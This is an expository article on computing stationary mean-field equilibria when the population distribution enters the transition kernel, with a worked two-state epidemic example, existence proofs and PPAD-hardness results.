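# Computing stationary mean-field equilibria when the population distribution enters the transition kernel

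## The game, its stationary equilibrium, and the loop between policy and population

A mean-field game is a model of strategic behaviour in a very large population. Each agent has a state, such as a position on a map or a condition of health, and takes actions that earn rewards and move it from one state to another. Other agents matter only through the population distribution, which is the share of agents in each state. Because the model treats the population as a continuum, no single agent can change these shares, so each takes them as given. A stationary mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a distribution. The policy is optimal for a single agent given the distribution, and the distribution stays constant when everyone follows the policy, even though individual agents keep changing state.

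The model uses a continuum of players largely for computational reasons. In an exact analysis of a game with many players, each strategy depends on the state of every rival, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of players. Light (2026), in *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions*, presents the mean-field equilibrium as the workable approximation for such games, and adds that the exact equilibrium is also implausible in large populations because no player can track every competitor.

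Economists studied games of this kind before they were called mean field games. Jovanovic and Rosenthal, in *Anonymous Sequential Games* (1988), studied dynamic games among a continuum of players who affect one another only through a distribution. Hopenhayn (1992) used a stationary equilibrium to describe an industry in which individual firms grow, shrink and close while the distribution of firms stays constant. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) and Lasry and Lions (2007) then independently developed the general theory in continuous time, and the name "mean field game" comes from Lasry and Lions. In industrial economics, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) developed a closely related model in which a firm tracks its own state and the long-run average state of its industry. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, trace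 the version with discrete time and finitely many states to work by Gomes, Mohr and Souza in 2010.

### One agent's problem

Without the other agents, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent who chooses repeatedly under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, a reward r(s,a), and a transition kernel P(s'|s,a), which is the probability of moving from state s to state s' under action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and it is stationary if it does not change with time.

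The agent lives forever and discounts future rewards by a factor γ below 1, so a reward t periods from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward today. A steady reward of 1 per period is therefore worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) in total. This total is called the effective horizon, which is 10 periods when γ is 0.9 and 100 periods when γ is 0.99.

Write V(s) for the most that an agent can expect in total when starting from state s. Then V solves the Bellman equation

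V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s') }.

The expression in braces is the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. A policy that picks an action with the highest such value in every state is optimal, so there is always an optimal stationary policy that doesn't randomise. If two actions tie for the highest value, every way of randomising between them is optimal too. Ties matter much more in a game than for a single agent, because an equilibrium may exist only at a tie.

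### Two ways for the population to enter

Let μ(s) be the share of the population in state s. The population distribution μ, or mean field, can enter an agent's decision problem through the reward, r(s,a,μ), or through the transition kernel, P(s'|s,a,μ). A game has reward coupling if only the reward depends on μ. It has kernel coupling if the transition probabilities depend on μ, whether or not the reward does too. In *Bench-MFG*, a set of test problems for stationary mean-field games, Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) call games with kernel coupling "dynamics-coupled" and remark that researchers have so far studied them less than games with reward coupling.

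Crowding can be modelled through either the rewards or the transitions. In the beach bar problem, a standard test case, agents spread out along a line, want to be near a bar in the middle, and pay a penalty proportional to the share of people at their own spot. This is reward coupling, because the crowd makes a spot less attractive but doesn't affect whether a step towards it succeeds. Magnino and colleagues also consider a game on a grid of 25 cells in which the crowd is a physical obstacle. A step into a cell succeeds with probability 1 − μ(y)/τ, where μ(y) is the share of the population already in that cell and τ is its capacity. With τ at 0.18, the value in their tests, a step into a cell that holds 9 per cent of the population succeeds half the time, and a step into a cell that holds 18 per cent always fails. People would probably spread out in both games, though not to the same extent.

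Traffic has a similar effect in a taxi game from *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021). A taxi fails to move with a probability of ten times the share of taxis on its tile, up to a maximum of 0.7, which is reached when 7 per cent of the fleet is on the tile.

Kernel coupling also arises in models without space. Light describes a market of many retailers, where each retailer's state is its stock. Each period, the retailer orders up to some level a, random demand D arrives, and next period's starting stock is a − D, or zero if demand exceeds a. When a shop runs out, part of its unmet demand moves to other shops. Rivals' stock therefore affects a retailer's demand, which changes both its earnings and how quickly its own stock runs down.

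Infection is the clearest example. The chance of catching a disease rises with the share of people who have it, and the population distribution determines that share.

### The two conditions and the loop between them

Suppose the population is at μ and everybody follows π. One period later the distribution is

Γ(μ,π)(s') = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a,μ).

In this population update, each term is the fraction of agents who start in s, choose a and end up in s'. Under reward coupling, P does not depend on μ, so the update is linear in μ. Under kernel coupling, μ multiplies a P that also depends on μ, so the update is nonlinear.

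Next, let J(π;μ) be the expected discounted reward of one agent who starts in a state drawn at random from μ and follows π, while μ stays fixed in the reward and in the kernel. A μ held fixed in this way is a frozen population. Freezing it leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, and a policy that is optimal in that process is a best response to μ. A pair (π\*,μ\*) is a stationary mean-field equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

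- Optimality: J(π\*;μ\*) ≥ J(π;μ\*) for every policy π.
- Stability: μ\* = Γ(μ\*,π\*).

*When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) uses this form of the definition. Light's definition is slightly stronger, requiring the policy to be optimal from every starting state and not just on average over μ. The two definitions can differ only about behaviour in states that nobody occupies.

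Each condition takes for granted what the other one is supposed to deliver. To find the best policy one needs the distribution, and to find the distribution one needs the policy. It helps to write the two halves as maps. Let BR(μ) be the set of best responses to μ, and let M(π) be the set of stationary distributions of π, meaning all μ with μ = Γ(μ,π). The loop is then

μ → BR → π → M → μ,

and an equilibrium is a pair that one trip round the loop can bring back to itself: π lies in BR(μ) and μ lies in M(π).

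Kernel coupling puts μ into this loop in more places than reward coupling does. With reward coupling, μ affects only how much an agent values each outcome. With kernel coupling, μ also changes the transition probabilities, both when an agent chooses a policy and when the whole population follows it. This adds little difficulty to computing the map BR, because fixing the population fixes the kernel, and any single-agent method then applies. The map M is harder to compute because the unknown μ appears on both sides of a nonlinear equation, and one policy can have several stationary distributions. Monotonicity, the usual assumption for proving that an equilibrium is unique, cannot be used here in its standard form, which requires a kernel that does not depend on μ.

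Any attempt to compute an equilibrium also needs a measure of how far off the current answer is. The usual one is exploitability. Let μ^π be the stationary distribution of π. Then

E(π) = maxπ' J(π';μ^π) − J(π;μ^π),

which is the most that one agent could gain by deviating while everybody else keeps to π. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π and μ^π form an equilibrium. It is measured in units of reward, so a value of 0.1 means little in a game with large payoffs and a lot in a game with small ones.

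### A two-state epidemic

Cui and Koeppl introduced a small epidemic game that others have since used. Agents are either susceptible or infected, and they choose between going out and keeping their distance. A susceptible agent who goes out catches the disease with probability 0.81 times the infected share, while one who keeps their distance cannot catch it. An infected agent recovers with probability 0.3 per period. The penalty per period is 1 for being infected and 0.5 for keeping one's distance. The game starts with 60 per cent of the population infected and ends after 50 periods. Magnino and colleagues turned this into a stationary game with discounting, changed the parameter values, and let agents choose among five levels of contact between 0 and 1.

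A version with their numbers and only the two extreme levels of contact is small enough to solve by hand. Write a for the contact level, which is 0 or 1, and x for the infected share. Since there are only two states, x describes the whole distribution. The rules are:

- A susceptible agent becomes infected with probability 0.5 · a · x.
- An infected agent recovers with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does.
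- The reward is a, minus 5 if the agent is infected.
- The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The intermediate levels can be dropped without loss because the reward and the risk of infection are both proportional to contact. An agent who chooses contact with probability 0.25 gets the same average reward and infection risk as one who always chooses the level 0.25. The reward does not depend on μ, so agents affect one another only through the kernel.

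Infected agents always choose contact, because it earns them 1 and does not slow their recovery. Their payoff is therefore 1 − 5 = −4 per period. As a simplification, the model also assumes that contact does not make them more infectious. Only susceptible agents face a nontrivial choice, which is described by the probability c that they choose contact.

The game has two equilibria. In one, the disease persists, with an infected share of about 0.106 and a mean contact among the susceptible of about 0.224. The infected share stays constant because new infections per period (0.894 × 0.5 × 0.224 × 0.106, or about 1.06 per cent of the population) equal recoveries (0.1 × 0.106). Contact gives a susceptible agent a payoff of 1 now at a 5.3 per cent risk of infection, and at this infected share the gain exactly offsets the expected loss. Every value of c is therefore a best response, including the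 0.224 that keeps the infected share constant. In the other equilibrium, nobody is infected, so contact carries no risk and everybody chooses it.

In the disease-free equilibrium, each agent earns 1 per period, worth 10 in total. In the equilibrium with infection, a susceptible agent's expected total is 0, because avoiding contact forever is a best response there and earns nothing.

The example also shows what exploitability measures. If no susceptible agent ever has contact, the disease dies out. A single deviator could then earn 1 in every period by choosing contact, at no risk, so the policy's exploitability is 10. Suppose instead that everybody always chooses contact and that infection has settled at its long-run share under this policy, 0.8. The average reward is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−4) = −3 per period, or −30 in total. A deviator who avoids contact whenever susceptible can expect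 a total of about −16.8, so the exploitability is about 13.2.

The full-contact policy in the second calculation also has a disease-free stationary distribution, where its exploitability is 0. When a policy has more than one stationary distribution, as this one does, the definition doesn't give a single exploitability unless we specify which distribution to use. Magnino and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that every policy has exactly one stationary distribution, but their own epidemic game violates that assumption at the parameters they use.

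### Why an equilibrium exists

If the reward and the kernel are continuous in μ, at least one stationary equilibrium exists. The proof uses Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that send each point of a set to a subset of that set. Such maps are needed here because best responses can tie. The theorem assumes that the set is closed, bounded and convex, as the set of all population distributions is. It also assumes that every image is non-empty and convex, and that the map has a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of pairs, each made up of a point and a member of its image, converges, the limit is also such a pair. Under these assumptions, some point belongs to its own image.

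Under kernel coupling, the loop itself, which sends μ to the stationary distributions of all its best responses, cannot serve as the map because its values need not be convex. In the epidemic, the only best response to an infected share of 0 is full contact, whose stationary distributions have infected shares of 0 and 0.8, and these two points do not form a convex set.

One can get round this by freezing the population in both halves of the loop. Neumann (2019), in *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, who worked in continuous time, described a map of this kind, and the idea carries over to discrete time. Let φ(μ) contain every distribution ν that would persist if agents followed some best response to μ while the kernel stayed frozen at μ. To see that φ(μ) is convex, describe agents by the share z(s,a) = ν(s)π(a|s) who are in state s and take action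 a. These shares have to satisfy the following:

- They are non-negative and add up to 1.
- They balance: for every s', Σₐ z(s',a) = Σₛ Σₐ z(s,a) P(s'|s,a,μ).
- They are zero for every action that is not optimal in its state against μ.

With μ fixed, these conditions are linear in z, so any mixture of two solutions is also a solution and the set is convex. It is non-empty because a finite decision process always has an optimal policy and a finite Markov chain always has a stationary distribution. The graph is closed because V is continuous in μ, so an action that is optimal at every point of a converging sequence of distributions is also optimal at the limit. Kakutani's theorem then gives a μ in φ(μ). Some best response to this μ makes μ stationary under the kernel evaluated at μ, so both equilibrium conditions hold.

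For finite-horizon games, Cui and Koeppl and Guo and Laurière apply the same theorem more directly, to the map from policies to best responses. This works because the starting distribution is given, so each policy generates exactly one path of distributions, which can be computed forward period by period. The problem of several stationary distributions therefore does not arise.

In the epidemic, susceptible agents prefer full contact when x is below 0.106. With the risk frozen at 0.5x, the infected share among agents who behave this way settles at 5x/(1+5x), so φ climbs from 0 to about 0.345 as x goes from 0 to 0.106. Above 0.106, susceptible agents avoid contact and φ is 0. At 0.106, every mixture is a best response, so φ gives the whole interval from 0 to 0.345, and its graph has a vertical segment joining the two branches. Equilibria are the points where the graph meets the diagonal, which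 happens at 0 and on the vertical segment. If agents could not randomise, the graph would lose this segment and jump across the diagonal, so the equilibrium with infection would disappear.

With two states, we can read the equilibrium off the picture. In general, the theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists, but not where it lies or how many there are. In the epidemic, the disease-free equilibrium alone satisfies the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee an endemic equilibrium, which is the one an epidemiologist would care about. Neumann states that her existence proof is non-constructive and reveals nothing about the properties of the equilibria.

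Yardim and colleagues proved that computing a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when the reward and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous in μ, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in μ. This is a stronger condition than the continuity that existence requires. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, by arguments related to fixed-point theorems, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the hardest of them, the PPAD-complete problems. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game with many players is also PPAD-complete, so in the worst case, passing to a continuum of agents does not make an equilibrium easier to compute. The result does not settle how hard the problem is for games with more structure than Lipschitz continuity.

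## The stationary distribution of a fixed policy: from a linear system to a nonlinear equation

Suppose everybody follows the same fixed policy π. The only part of the equilibrium problem left is to compute the map M, which means finding a distribution μ with μ = Γ(μ,π). This half of the loop involves no optimisation, and under reward coupling it is routine. Under kernel coupling, the equation can have several solutions, the standard method can fail, and in the worst case solving it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

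### When the kernel does not depend on the population

Under reward coupling, the policy fixes the transition probabilities once and for all. An agent in state s moves to s' with probability P^π(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a), and μ is stationary if

μ(s') = Σₛ μ(s) P^π(s'|s) for every s', and Σₛ μ(s) = 1.

This is a linear system with one unknown per state, which a computer can solve directly even for thousands of states. If agents can get from every state to every other state, the chain is irreducible and the solution is unique. Repeating the update converges to this solution from any starting distribution if the chain is also aperiodic, meaning that the possible times for returning to a state have no common divisor greater than one.

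The epidemic game becomes linear if people catch the disease from a contaminated well instead of from one another, so that contact carries a fixed risk q per period. At full contact, new infections (1−x)q then balance recoveries 0.1x exactly when the infected share x is q/(q + 0.1).

### When it does

With infection from person to person, the risk q becomes 0.5x, and the unknown now appears inside the matrix as well as in front of it:

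μ(s') = Σₛ μ(s) P^π(s'|s,μ).

A nonlinear Markov chain is a process whose transition probabilities depend on its own current distribution. *On ergodic properties of nonlinear Markov chains and stochastic McKean-Vlasov equations* (Butkovsky, 2013) traces the idea to Henry McKean's work on plasma. *Nonlinear Markov Chains with Finite State Space* (Neumann, 2020) points out that the population in a finite mean-field game is such a chain. If the kernel is continuous in μ, one step of the chain maps the set of distributions continuously into itself, so at least one stationary distribution exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Kakutani's theorem for set-valued maps is not needed, because a fixed policy already specifies how to choose between equally good actions.

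At full contact, the infected share one period later is

x + 0.5x(1 − x) − 0.1x = 1.4x − 0.5x².

Setting this equal to x gives x(0.4 − 0.5x) = 0, so both 0 and 0.8 are stationary. Yet each frozen chain has only one stationary distribution. With the risk frozen at 0.5x, the formula for the well gives an infected share of 5x/(1 + 5x). This share is 0 when x is frozen at 0 and 0.8 when x is frozen at 0.8, but it is two thirds when x is frozen at 0.4, so 0.4 is not stationary. The nonlinear chain can have several stationary distributions even when every frozen kernel has only one, because more than one frozen value of x can equal the infected share it produces.

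The number of solutions also depends on the policy. If susceptible agents choose contact with probability c, infection persists at a share of 1 − 0.2/c when c is above 0.2. When c is at or below 0.2, the only stationary share is 0.

A model can have several stationary distributions even without the epidemic property that nobody can become infected once nobody is. Neumann gives a two-state example in continuous time. If m is the share in the first state, agents leave that state at rate (29/3)m² − 16m + 22/3 and leave the other at rate m² + m + 1. Both rates are positive for every m, so every frozen chain is irreducible, but the shares 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are all stationary. The share converges to 0.25 if it starts below 0.5 and to 0.75 if it starts above 0.5.

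Butkovsky goes further and gives a chain with a continuum of stationary distributions. In its basic form, agents in state 1 move to state 2 with probability k·μ(2), and agents in state 2 move to state 1 with probability k·μ(1). The flow is k·μ(1)μ(2) in each direction, so the flows cancel for every μ. He adds upper and lower limits that keep all the transition probabilities positive, and an interval of distributions remains stationary.

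With kernel coupling, the population update can be any continuous map F from distributions to distributions. If every agent moves to s' with probability F(μ)(s'), whatever its present state, the population update is F. A method that finds a stationary distribution for every continuous kernel would therefore find a fixed point of every continuous map on the set of distributions.

### Repeating the update

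For an ordinary chain, the simplest method is to apply the update until the distribution stops changing. Magnino and colleagues take the same approach under kernel coupling, applying the update a fixed number of times and treating the result as the policy's stationary distribution. In the epidemic at full contact, an infected share that starts at 1 per cent grows by about 40 per cent per period at first and passes 0.78 in the 21st period. The share converges to 0.8 from every starting value except 0, so the method finds the disease-free distribution only if it starts there.

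Light gives an example in which iterating the population forward fails to find the stationary distribution. There are two states and one action, and from either state an agent moves to state 1 with a probability equal to the share of agents in state 2. If a share α of the population is in state 1, the share is 1 − α one period later and α again the period after that. This repeats forever unless α = 1/2, which is the stationary distribution and, because there is only one action, also the equilibrium.

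In an ordinary chain, cycles of this kind require some transition probabilities to be zero, but Butkovsky's older version of the flip cycles with only positive ones. Averaging over time does not always recover the stationary distribution either. In Light's example, the average of α and 1 − α is 1/2, which happens to be correct. But Light (2023), in *Invariant Distributions in Nonlinear Markov Chains with Aggregators*, alters the chain slightly so that the share in one state can alternate between 0.7 and 0.3, which average to 0.5, although the unique stationary share is about 0.49. The error is small here, but averaging for longer does not remove it.

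The flip can happen only in discrete time, where everybody moves at once. In continuous time, a two-state population moves continuously along a line, so it cannot jump over a stationary point. Neumann proves that if there is only one such point, the population converges to it. With three states the population can circle, and she constructs an example that behaves like a frictionless pendulum. *Uniform-in-Time Convergence Rates to a Nonlinear Markov Chain* (2025) gives an example with chaotic behaviour and says that chaos is possible with four or more states. In discrete time, two states are enough. If x is the share in state 2 and everybody moves there with probability 4x(1 − x), then x follows the logistic map, a textbook case of chaos.

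Instead of updating the distribution period by period, one can freeze the kernel, solve the resulting linear system exactly, freeze the kernel again at the solution, and repeat. In the epidemic this is faster. Starting from 1 per cent, the infected share goes to 0.05, 0.19, 0.49, 0.71 and 0.78 in five rounds. Dong, Light and Tong (2026), in *Computing Stationary Equilibria in Measure-Dependent Markov Systems*, build their methods on this separation between freezing the kernel and solving the linear system. They construct a two-state chain in which freezing and solving converges but period-by-period updating does not. When the kernel is frozen with a share a in state 2, the chain settles at a share of 3/4 − a/2. Each round of freezing and solving therefore halves the distance to the stationary share of 1/2. In a single period, however, the share moves by between 1 and 1.5 times the gap between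 a and 3/4 − a/2, so it overshoots. Near 1/2, each update reverses the deviation and enlarges it by a quarter, and the share eventually alternates between about 0.21 and 0.79.

The ordinary update can also converge when freezing and solving does not, so neither procedure is safer in general. If a random half of the agents in Light's example stay where they are each period, every frozen chain keeps the same stationary distribution, and freezing and solving still flips between α and 1 − α. But the ordinary update now gives α/2 + (1 − α)/2 = 1/2 after one period.

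### How much one update can magnify a difference

Whether repetition works depends on what the update does to the distance between two distributions. Let ‖μ − μ'‖ be the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. It is twice the fraction of agents one would have to move to turn μ into μ', so it is at most 2. Yardim and colleagues use the bound

‖Γ(μ,π) − Γ(μ',π)‖ ≤ L ‖μ − μ'‖, with L = K_μ + K_s/2 + K_a/2.

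The three constants describe the kernel:

- K_μ measures how strongly the kernel responds to the population. For an agent in a given state who takes a given action, a change of size d in μ alters the next-state probabilities by at most K_μ·d.
- K_s is the largest distance between the next-state distributions of two agents who take the same action in different states.
- K_a is the largest distance between the next-state distributions of two agents who take different actions in the same state.

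The bound has two terms, which come from comparing a population at μ with one at μ'. The populations face different kernels, which contributes up to K_μ‖μ − μ'‖. A fraction ½‖μ − μ'‖ of the agents are also in different states. Since π depends on the state, these agents may take different actions too, so their next-state distributions can differ by up to K_s + K_a. This contributes up to ½(K_s + K_a)‖μ − μ'‖.

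If L is below 1, the update is a contraction, so there is exactly one stationary distribution and repeating the update converges to it geometrically. With L = 0.9, the error falls by a factor of ten about every 22 updates. If L equals 1, the update is non-expansive, meaning that distances never grow but may not shrink. Light's example is in this case, with K_μ = 1 and K_s = K_a = 0. If L is above 1, the update may expand distances, and the bound guarantees nothing about repeated updates.

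Under reward coupling K_μ is zero and the update never expands, so any expansion must come from kernel coupling. The formula can still give a value above 1 under reward coupling, because it counts K_s and K_a separately even though two next-state distributions can never be more than 2 apart.

In the epidemic, K_μ is 0.5, K_s is 1.8 and K_a is 1, so L is 1.9. If everybody is committed to full contact, K_a drops out and L is 1.4. The update reaches this value near x = 0, where it multiplies a small infected share by 1.4. Repeating the update still converges to 0.8 from every positive start, because L describes the worst pair of distributions and an update that expands in one region can contract in another.

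Butkovsky determined how much kernel coupling a chain can bear before convergence is in doubt. Suppose that the next-state distributions of any two agents overlap by at least ω, whatever states they are in and whatever populations they face. This overlap makes agents forget where they came from, while K_μ measures how far the population feeds back on itself. Computing K_μ for the one policy in force, he proved the following:

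- If K_μ < ω, there is one stationary distribution, and after n updates the distance to it is at most 2(1 − ω + K_μ)ⁿ.
- If K_μ = ω, there is still only one, but the guarantee weakens to 2/(ωn).
- For every combination with 0 < ω < K_μ ≤ 1, some chain has several stationary distributions and some other chain fails to converge.

In the epidemic, a policy with contact probability c has K_μ = 0.5c and ω = 0.1, so Butkovsky's condition holds exactly when c is at most 0.2, which is also when the disease dies out. At c = 0.2 the update is x − 0.1x². The infected share then falls like 10/n, which matches his bound, and about 1 per cent of the population is still infected after 1,000 periods. The equilibrium with infection has c at about 0.224, which is outside this range, as is any policy that sustains an infection in this game. Proofs that assume a contraction for every policy therefore cannot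 cover the endemic equilibrium. Repeating the update still converges at the equilibrium policy, but slowly. Near the equilibrium share of 0.106, each update removes only 1.2 per cent of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about 58 periods.

A chain that fails the test over one period can still pass it over several. *On convergence rate bounds for a class of nonlinear Markov chains* (2022) notes that the same kind of inequality, applied to k periods together, also guarantees exponential convergence.

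### The class PPAD and the hardness theorem

The failures of repetition do not rule out a better algorithm. However, Yardim and colleagues proved that finding a stationary distribution of a fixed policy is PPAD-complete, so there is almost certainly no algorithm that is fast on every kernel.

End-of-the-Line is the problem that defines PPAD. It concerns a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the points form separate paths and loops. The input includes the start of one path, a point with an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the set is finite, so the given path has to end somewhere.

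The problem is difficult because the set contains all 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. The input consists of two small circuits that compute the next and previous points on a path, rather than a list of the arrows. Following the path always works, but it can take exponentially many steps in n, and nobody knows a polynomial-time shortcut. A problem is in PPAD if one can translate it into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. It is PPAD-hard if one can translate End-of-the-Line into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if both hold.

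Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial counterpart of Brouwer's theorem, shows that finding a fixed point fits this description. We cut the set of distributions into small cells and label each corner with a state whose share falls when we apply the map there. A walk from cell to cell through faces with the right labels ends in a cell whose corners carry every label. These corners are close together, yet each state's share falls at one of them, so the map hardly moves any point in the cell. The cells correspond to the points in End-of-the-Line, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

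The theorem uses approximate solutions because exact stationary shares can be irrational. Let |S| be the number of states. Given a kernel and a policy, the task is to find a μ for which no state's share changes by more than ε/|S| in one period. The average share is 1/|S|, so ε is the largest allowed change as a fraction of that average. The kernel also needs a finite description, so Yardim and colleagues allow only formulas that combine the shares using arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. They proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε > 0.

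Hardness at a fixed ε is a strong result because it rules out a fast method even for rough answers. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) recounts how this was proved for Nash equilibria. Proofs in 2006 showed hardness for errors that shrink exponentially, and then polynomially, as the number of actions grows. Rubinstein extended them to a constant error only in 2015.

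The task is hard in the worst case even though it only requires a distribution that changes slowly. Such a distribution need not be close to a stationary one. In the epidemic with c = 0.19, for example, only the disease-free state is stationary, but when 5 per cent of the population is infected, that share changes by just 0.0005 per period.

### From a circuit to a population

The proof starts from a problem that Rubinstein had shown to be PPAD-complete, which concerns generalised circuits. A generalised circuit has V nodes, each with a value p between 0 and 1, and gates that tie the values together. There are three types of gate:

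- A constant gate sets p(v) to 0 or to 1.
- A sum gate sets p(v) to g·p(u) + h·p(w), cut off at 0 and 1, with weights g and h between −1 and 1.
- A comparison gate sets p(v) to 1 if p(u) is clearly smaller than p(w) and to 0 if it is clearly larger. If the two are nearly equal, p(v) may take any value.

In an ordinary circuit, one computes the values in order from the inputs to the outputs. A generalised circuit may contain loops, so a node's value can depend on itself through other nodes. When it does, no such order exists, and the problem is to find values that satisfy all the gates at once, up to a small error.

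Yardim and colleagues turn such a circuit into a population whose agents have only one action, and so no decisions to make. Most agents stay in a base state b. Each gate adds one state sᵥ, where v is the node whose value the gate sets. The share of agents in sᵥ, written μ(sᵥ), represents the value of v through p(v) = min{1, μ(sᵥ)/θ}, where θ = 1/(8V). A share of θ represents the value 1, a share of θ/2 represents 1/2, and an empty state represents 0.

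The kernel has to make these shares obey the gates. Let Gᵥ(μ) be the value that the gate prescribes for v, computed from the shares that represent its inputs. An agent in sᵥ always returns to b in the next period. An agent in b moves to sᵥ with probability

θ·Gᵥ(μ) / max{1/4, μ(b)},

and stays in b if it moves to none of the gate states.

In each period, all agents in sᵥ leave, and a share equal to μ(b) times the probability above enters. As long as μ(b) is at least 1/4, the factors of μ(b) cancel, so the new share in sᵥ is exactly θ·Gᵥ(μ). If the population is stationary, this equals the old share, so μ(sᵥ)/θ = Gᵥ(μ), which is the condition the gate imposes. The population is stationary exactly when the circuit's values are consistent.

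The rest of the proof checks that the construction is sound. In a stationary distribution, each gate state holds at most θ of the population and all of them together hold at most 1/8, so at least 7/8 is in b and the cancellation is valid. The probabilities of leaving b add up to at most 1/2. A comparison gate would put a jump in the kernel, so the proof replaces the jump with a steep ramp to keep the kernel Lipschitz continuous. Dividing by θ turns an error of ε/|S| in a share into an error of less than 8ε in a value. A fast algorithm for approximate stationary distributions would therefore solve generalised circuits, and hence every problem in PPAD, quickly.

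A circuit with two nodes illustrates the construction. Node u is fixed at 1, and a sum gate sets p(v) to p(u) − p(v), so the only consistent value of p(v) is 1/2. With V = 2, the scale θ is 1/16, and the stationary population has 1/16 of the agents in the state for u, 1/32 in the state for v and 29/32 in the base state. If all agents start in the base state, the share in the state for v soon alternates between 0 and 1/16 forever, as in Light's example. A single loop like this is easy to solve by hand, but the hard cases are circuits with many gates and intersecting loops.

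### What kernel coupling adds

Mean-field games can also be hard to solve without kernel coupling. Yardim and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with a finite horizon, a given starting distribution and policies that may change over time, even with only two periods and a kernel that does not depend on μ. The distributions under a fixed policy are nevertheless easy to compute in such games, even with kernel coupling.

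The proof again encodes a generalised circuit, but it enforces the gates through rewards instead of the transition kernel. Each node gets an equal-sized group of agents, who choose between states labelled 1 and 0 in the first period. The fraction that chooses 1 is the node's value. In the second period, the rewards depend on the population. For a sum gate, the reward in state 1 is the amount by which the value falls short of its target, and the reward in state 0 is the amount by which the value exceeds it. If too few agents choose 1, state 1 gives the higher reward, so the policy is not a best response. Some agents have a reason to switch unless the value equals its target.

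The problem remains hard when the rewards are linear in μ, though the permitted error is then part of the input rather than a constant. For this case, Yardim and colleagues encode an ordinary two-player game. Half of the population represents each player. An agent's first move selects a strategy, and its reward in the second period is its expected payoff against the strategies the other half selected.

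Stationary games are also hard when only the reward depends on the population. Let the states be the strategies of a symmetric two-player game with payoff matrix A, let an agent's action be the state it occupies next, and let the reward in state s be the payoff Σₛ' A(s,s')μ(s') against an opponent drawn from the population. In a stationary equilibrium every agent is in a state with the highest payoff, so μ is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. Finding such an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete.

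Kernel coupling thus does not turn an easy equilibrium problem into a hard one. It changes which parts of the problem are hard:

| Task | Reward coupling only | Kernel coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a frozen population | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Stationary distribution of a fixed policy | Polynomial time (linear system) | PPAD-complete |
| Stationary equilibrium | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
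| Distributions under a fixed policy, finite horizon | One update per period | One update per period |
| Equilibrium with two periods | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

Under reward coupling, both halves of the loop are easy, and the difficulty is in making them agree. Under kernel coupling, finding the stationary distribution of a fixed policy is already as hard as finding an equilibrium. A short effective horizon does not make this step easier, because that distribution does not depend on rewards or the discount factor.

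This matters because many iterative algorithms need the stationary distribution of the current policy at every iteration. Yardim and colleagues note that Cui and Koeppl's method assumes a subroutine that computes it, and that such a subroutine may be intractable in general. Measuring progress by a policy's exploitability also requires a stationary distribution of that policy, so even checking a proposed equilibrium policy can be hard. Checking a proposed pair (π,μ) remains easy, because it only requires updating μ once and solving one single-agent decision problem.

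### How far a worst-case theorem reaches

PPAD-completeness means that no algorithm is fast on all kernels unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. It does not imply that the typical game, or any particular game, is hard. The hard kernels are translations of circuits and were not designed to resemble markets or epidemics. The theorem also concerns how the difficulty grows with the number of states. With two states, trying a fine grid of values for x finds every approximate solution, however erratic the kernel is.

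Even with many states, a kernel may depend on the population distribution μ only through a few aggregates, such as an average waiting time. When there are d aggregates, Dong and colleagues search over d numbers instead of all distributions. In the epidemic, d = 1. In the circuit construction, by contrast, the kernel responds to the share of almost every state separately. Even so, each gate has at most two input nodes, so the probability of moving from the base state to any one gate state depends on at most three shares. Only the probability of staying in the base state can depend on more, because it equals one minus the total probability of moving. Hardness is therefore possible even when each move probability depends on only a few shares. Congestion on a grid has the same local form, since the chance of entering a cell depends on the share in that cell, but it may have other features that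 exclude hardness.

The complexity results of 2025 and 2026 for neighbouring problems concern games with finitely many players, where the hardness comes from the players' choices. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete in discounted games where two players move through a set of states and one of them chooses in each state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) had already proved the hardness half in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, for a constant error and a discount factor of only 1/2, when players are required to do well from every state. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) studies correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a common signal. A linear program finds such an equilibrium in ordinary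 games. The paper proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete when each player chooses from a polytope, a many-sided region that can have exponentially many corners.

A small change in a game can make its equilibrium hard to approximate. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) studies firms that choose quantities in several overlapping markets. Up to a certain number of firms per market, the game is monotone and a polynomial-time algorithm approximates an equilibrium. Above that number, approximating an equilibrium to within a constant error is PPAD-hard, even if all markets have the same demand function and each firm sells in a bounded number of them.

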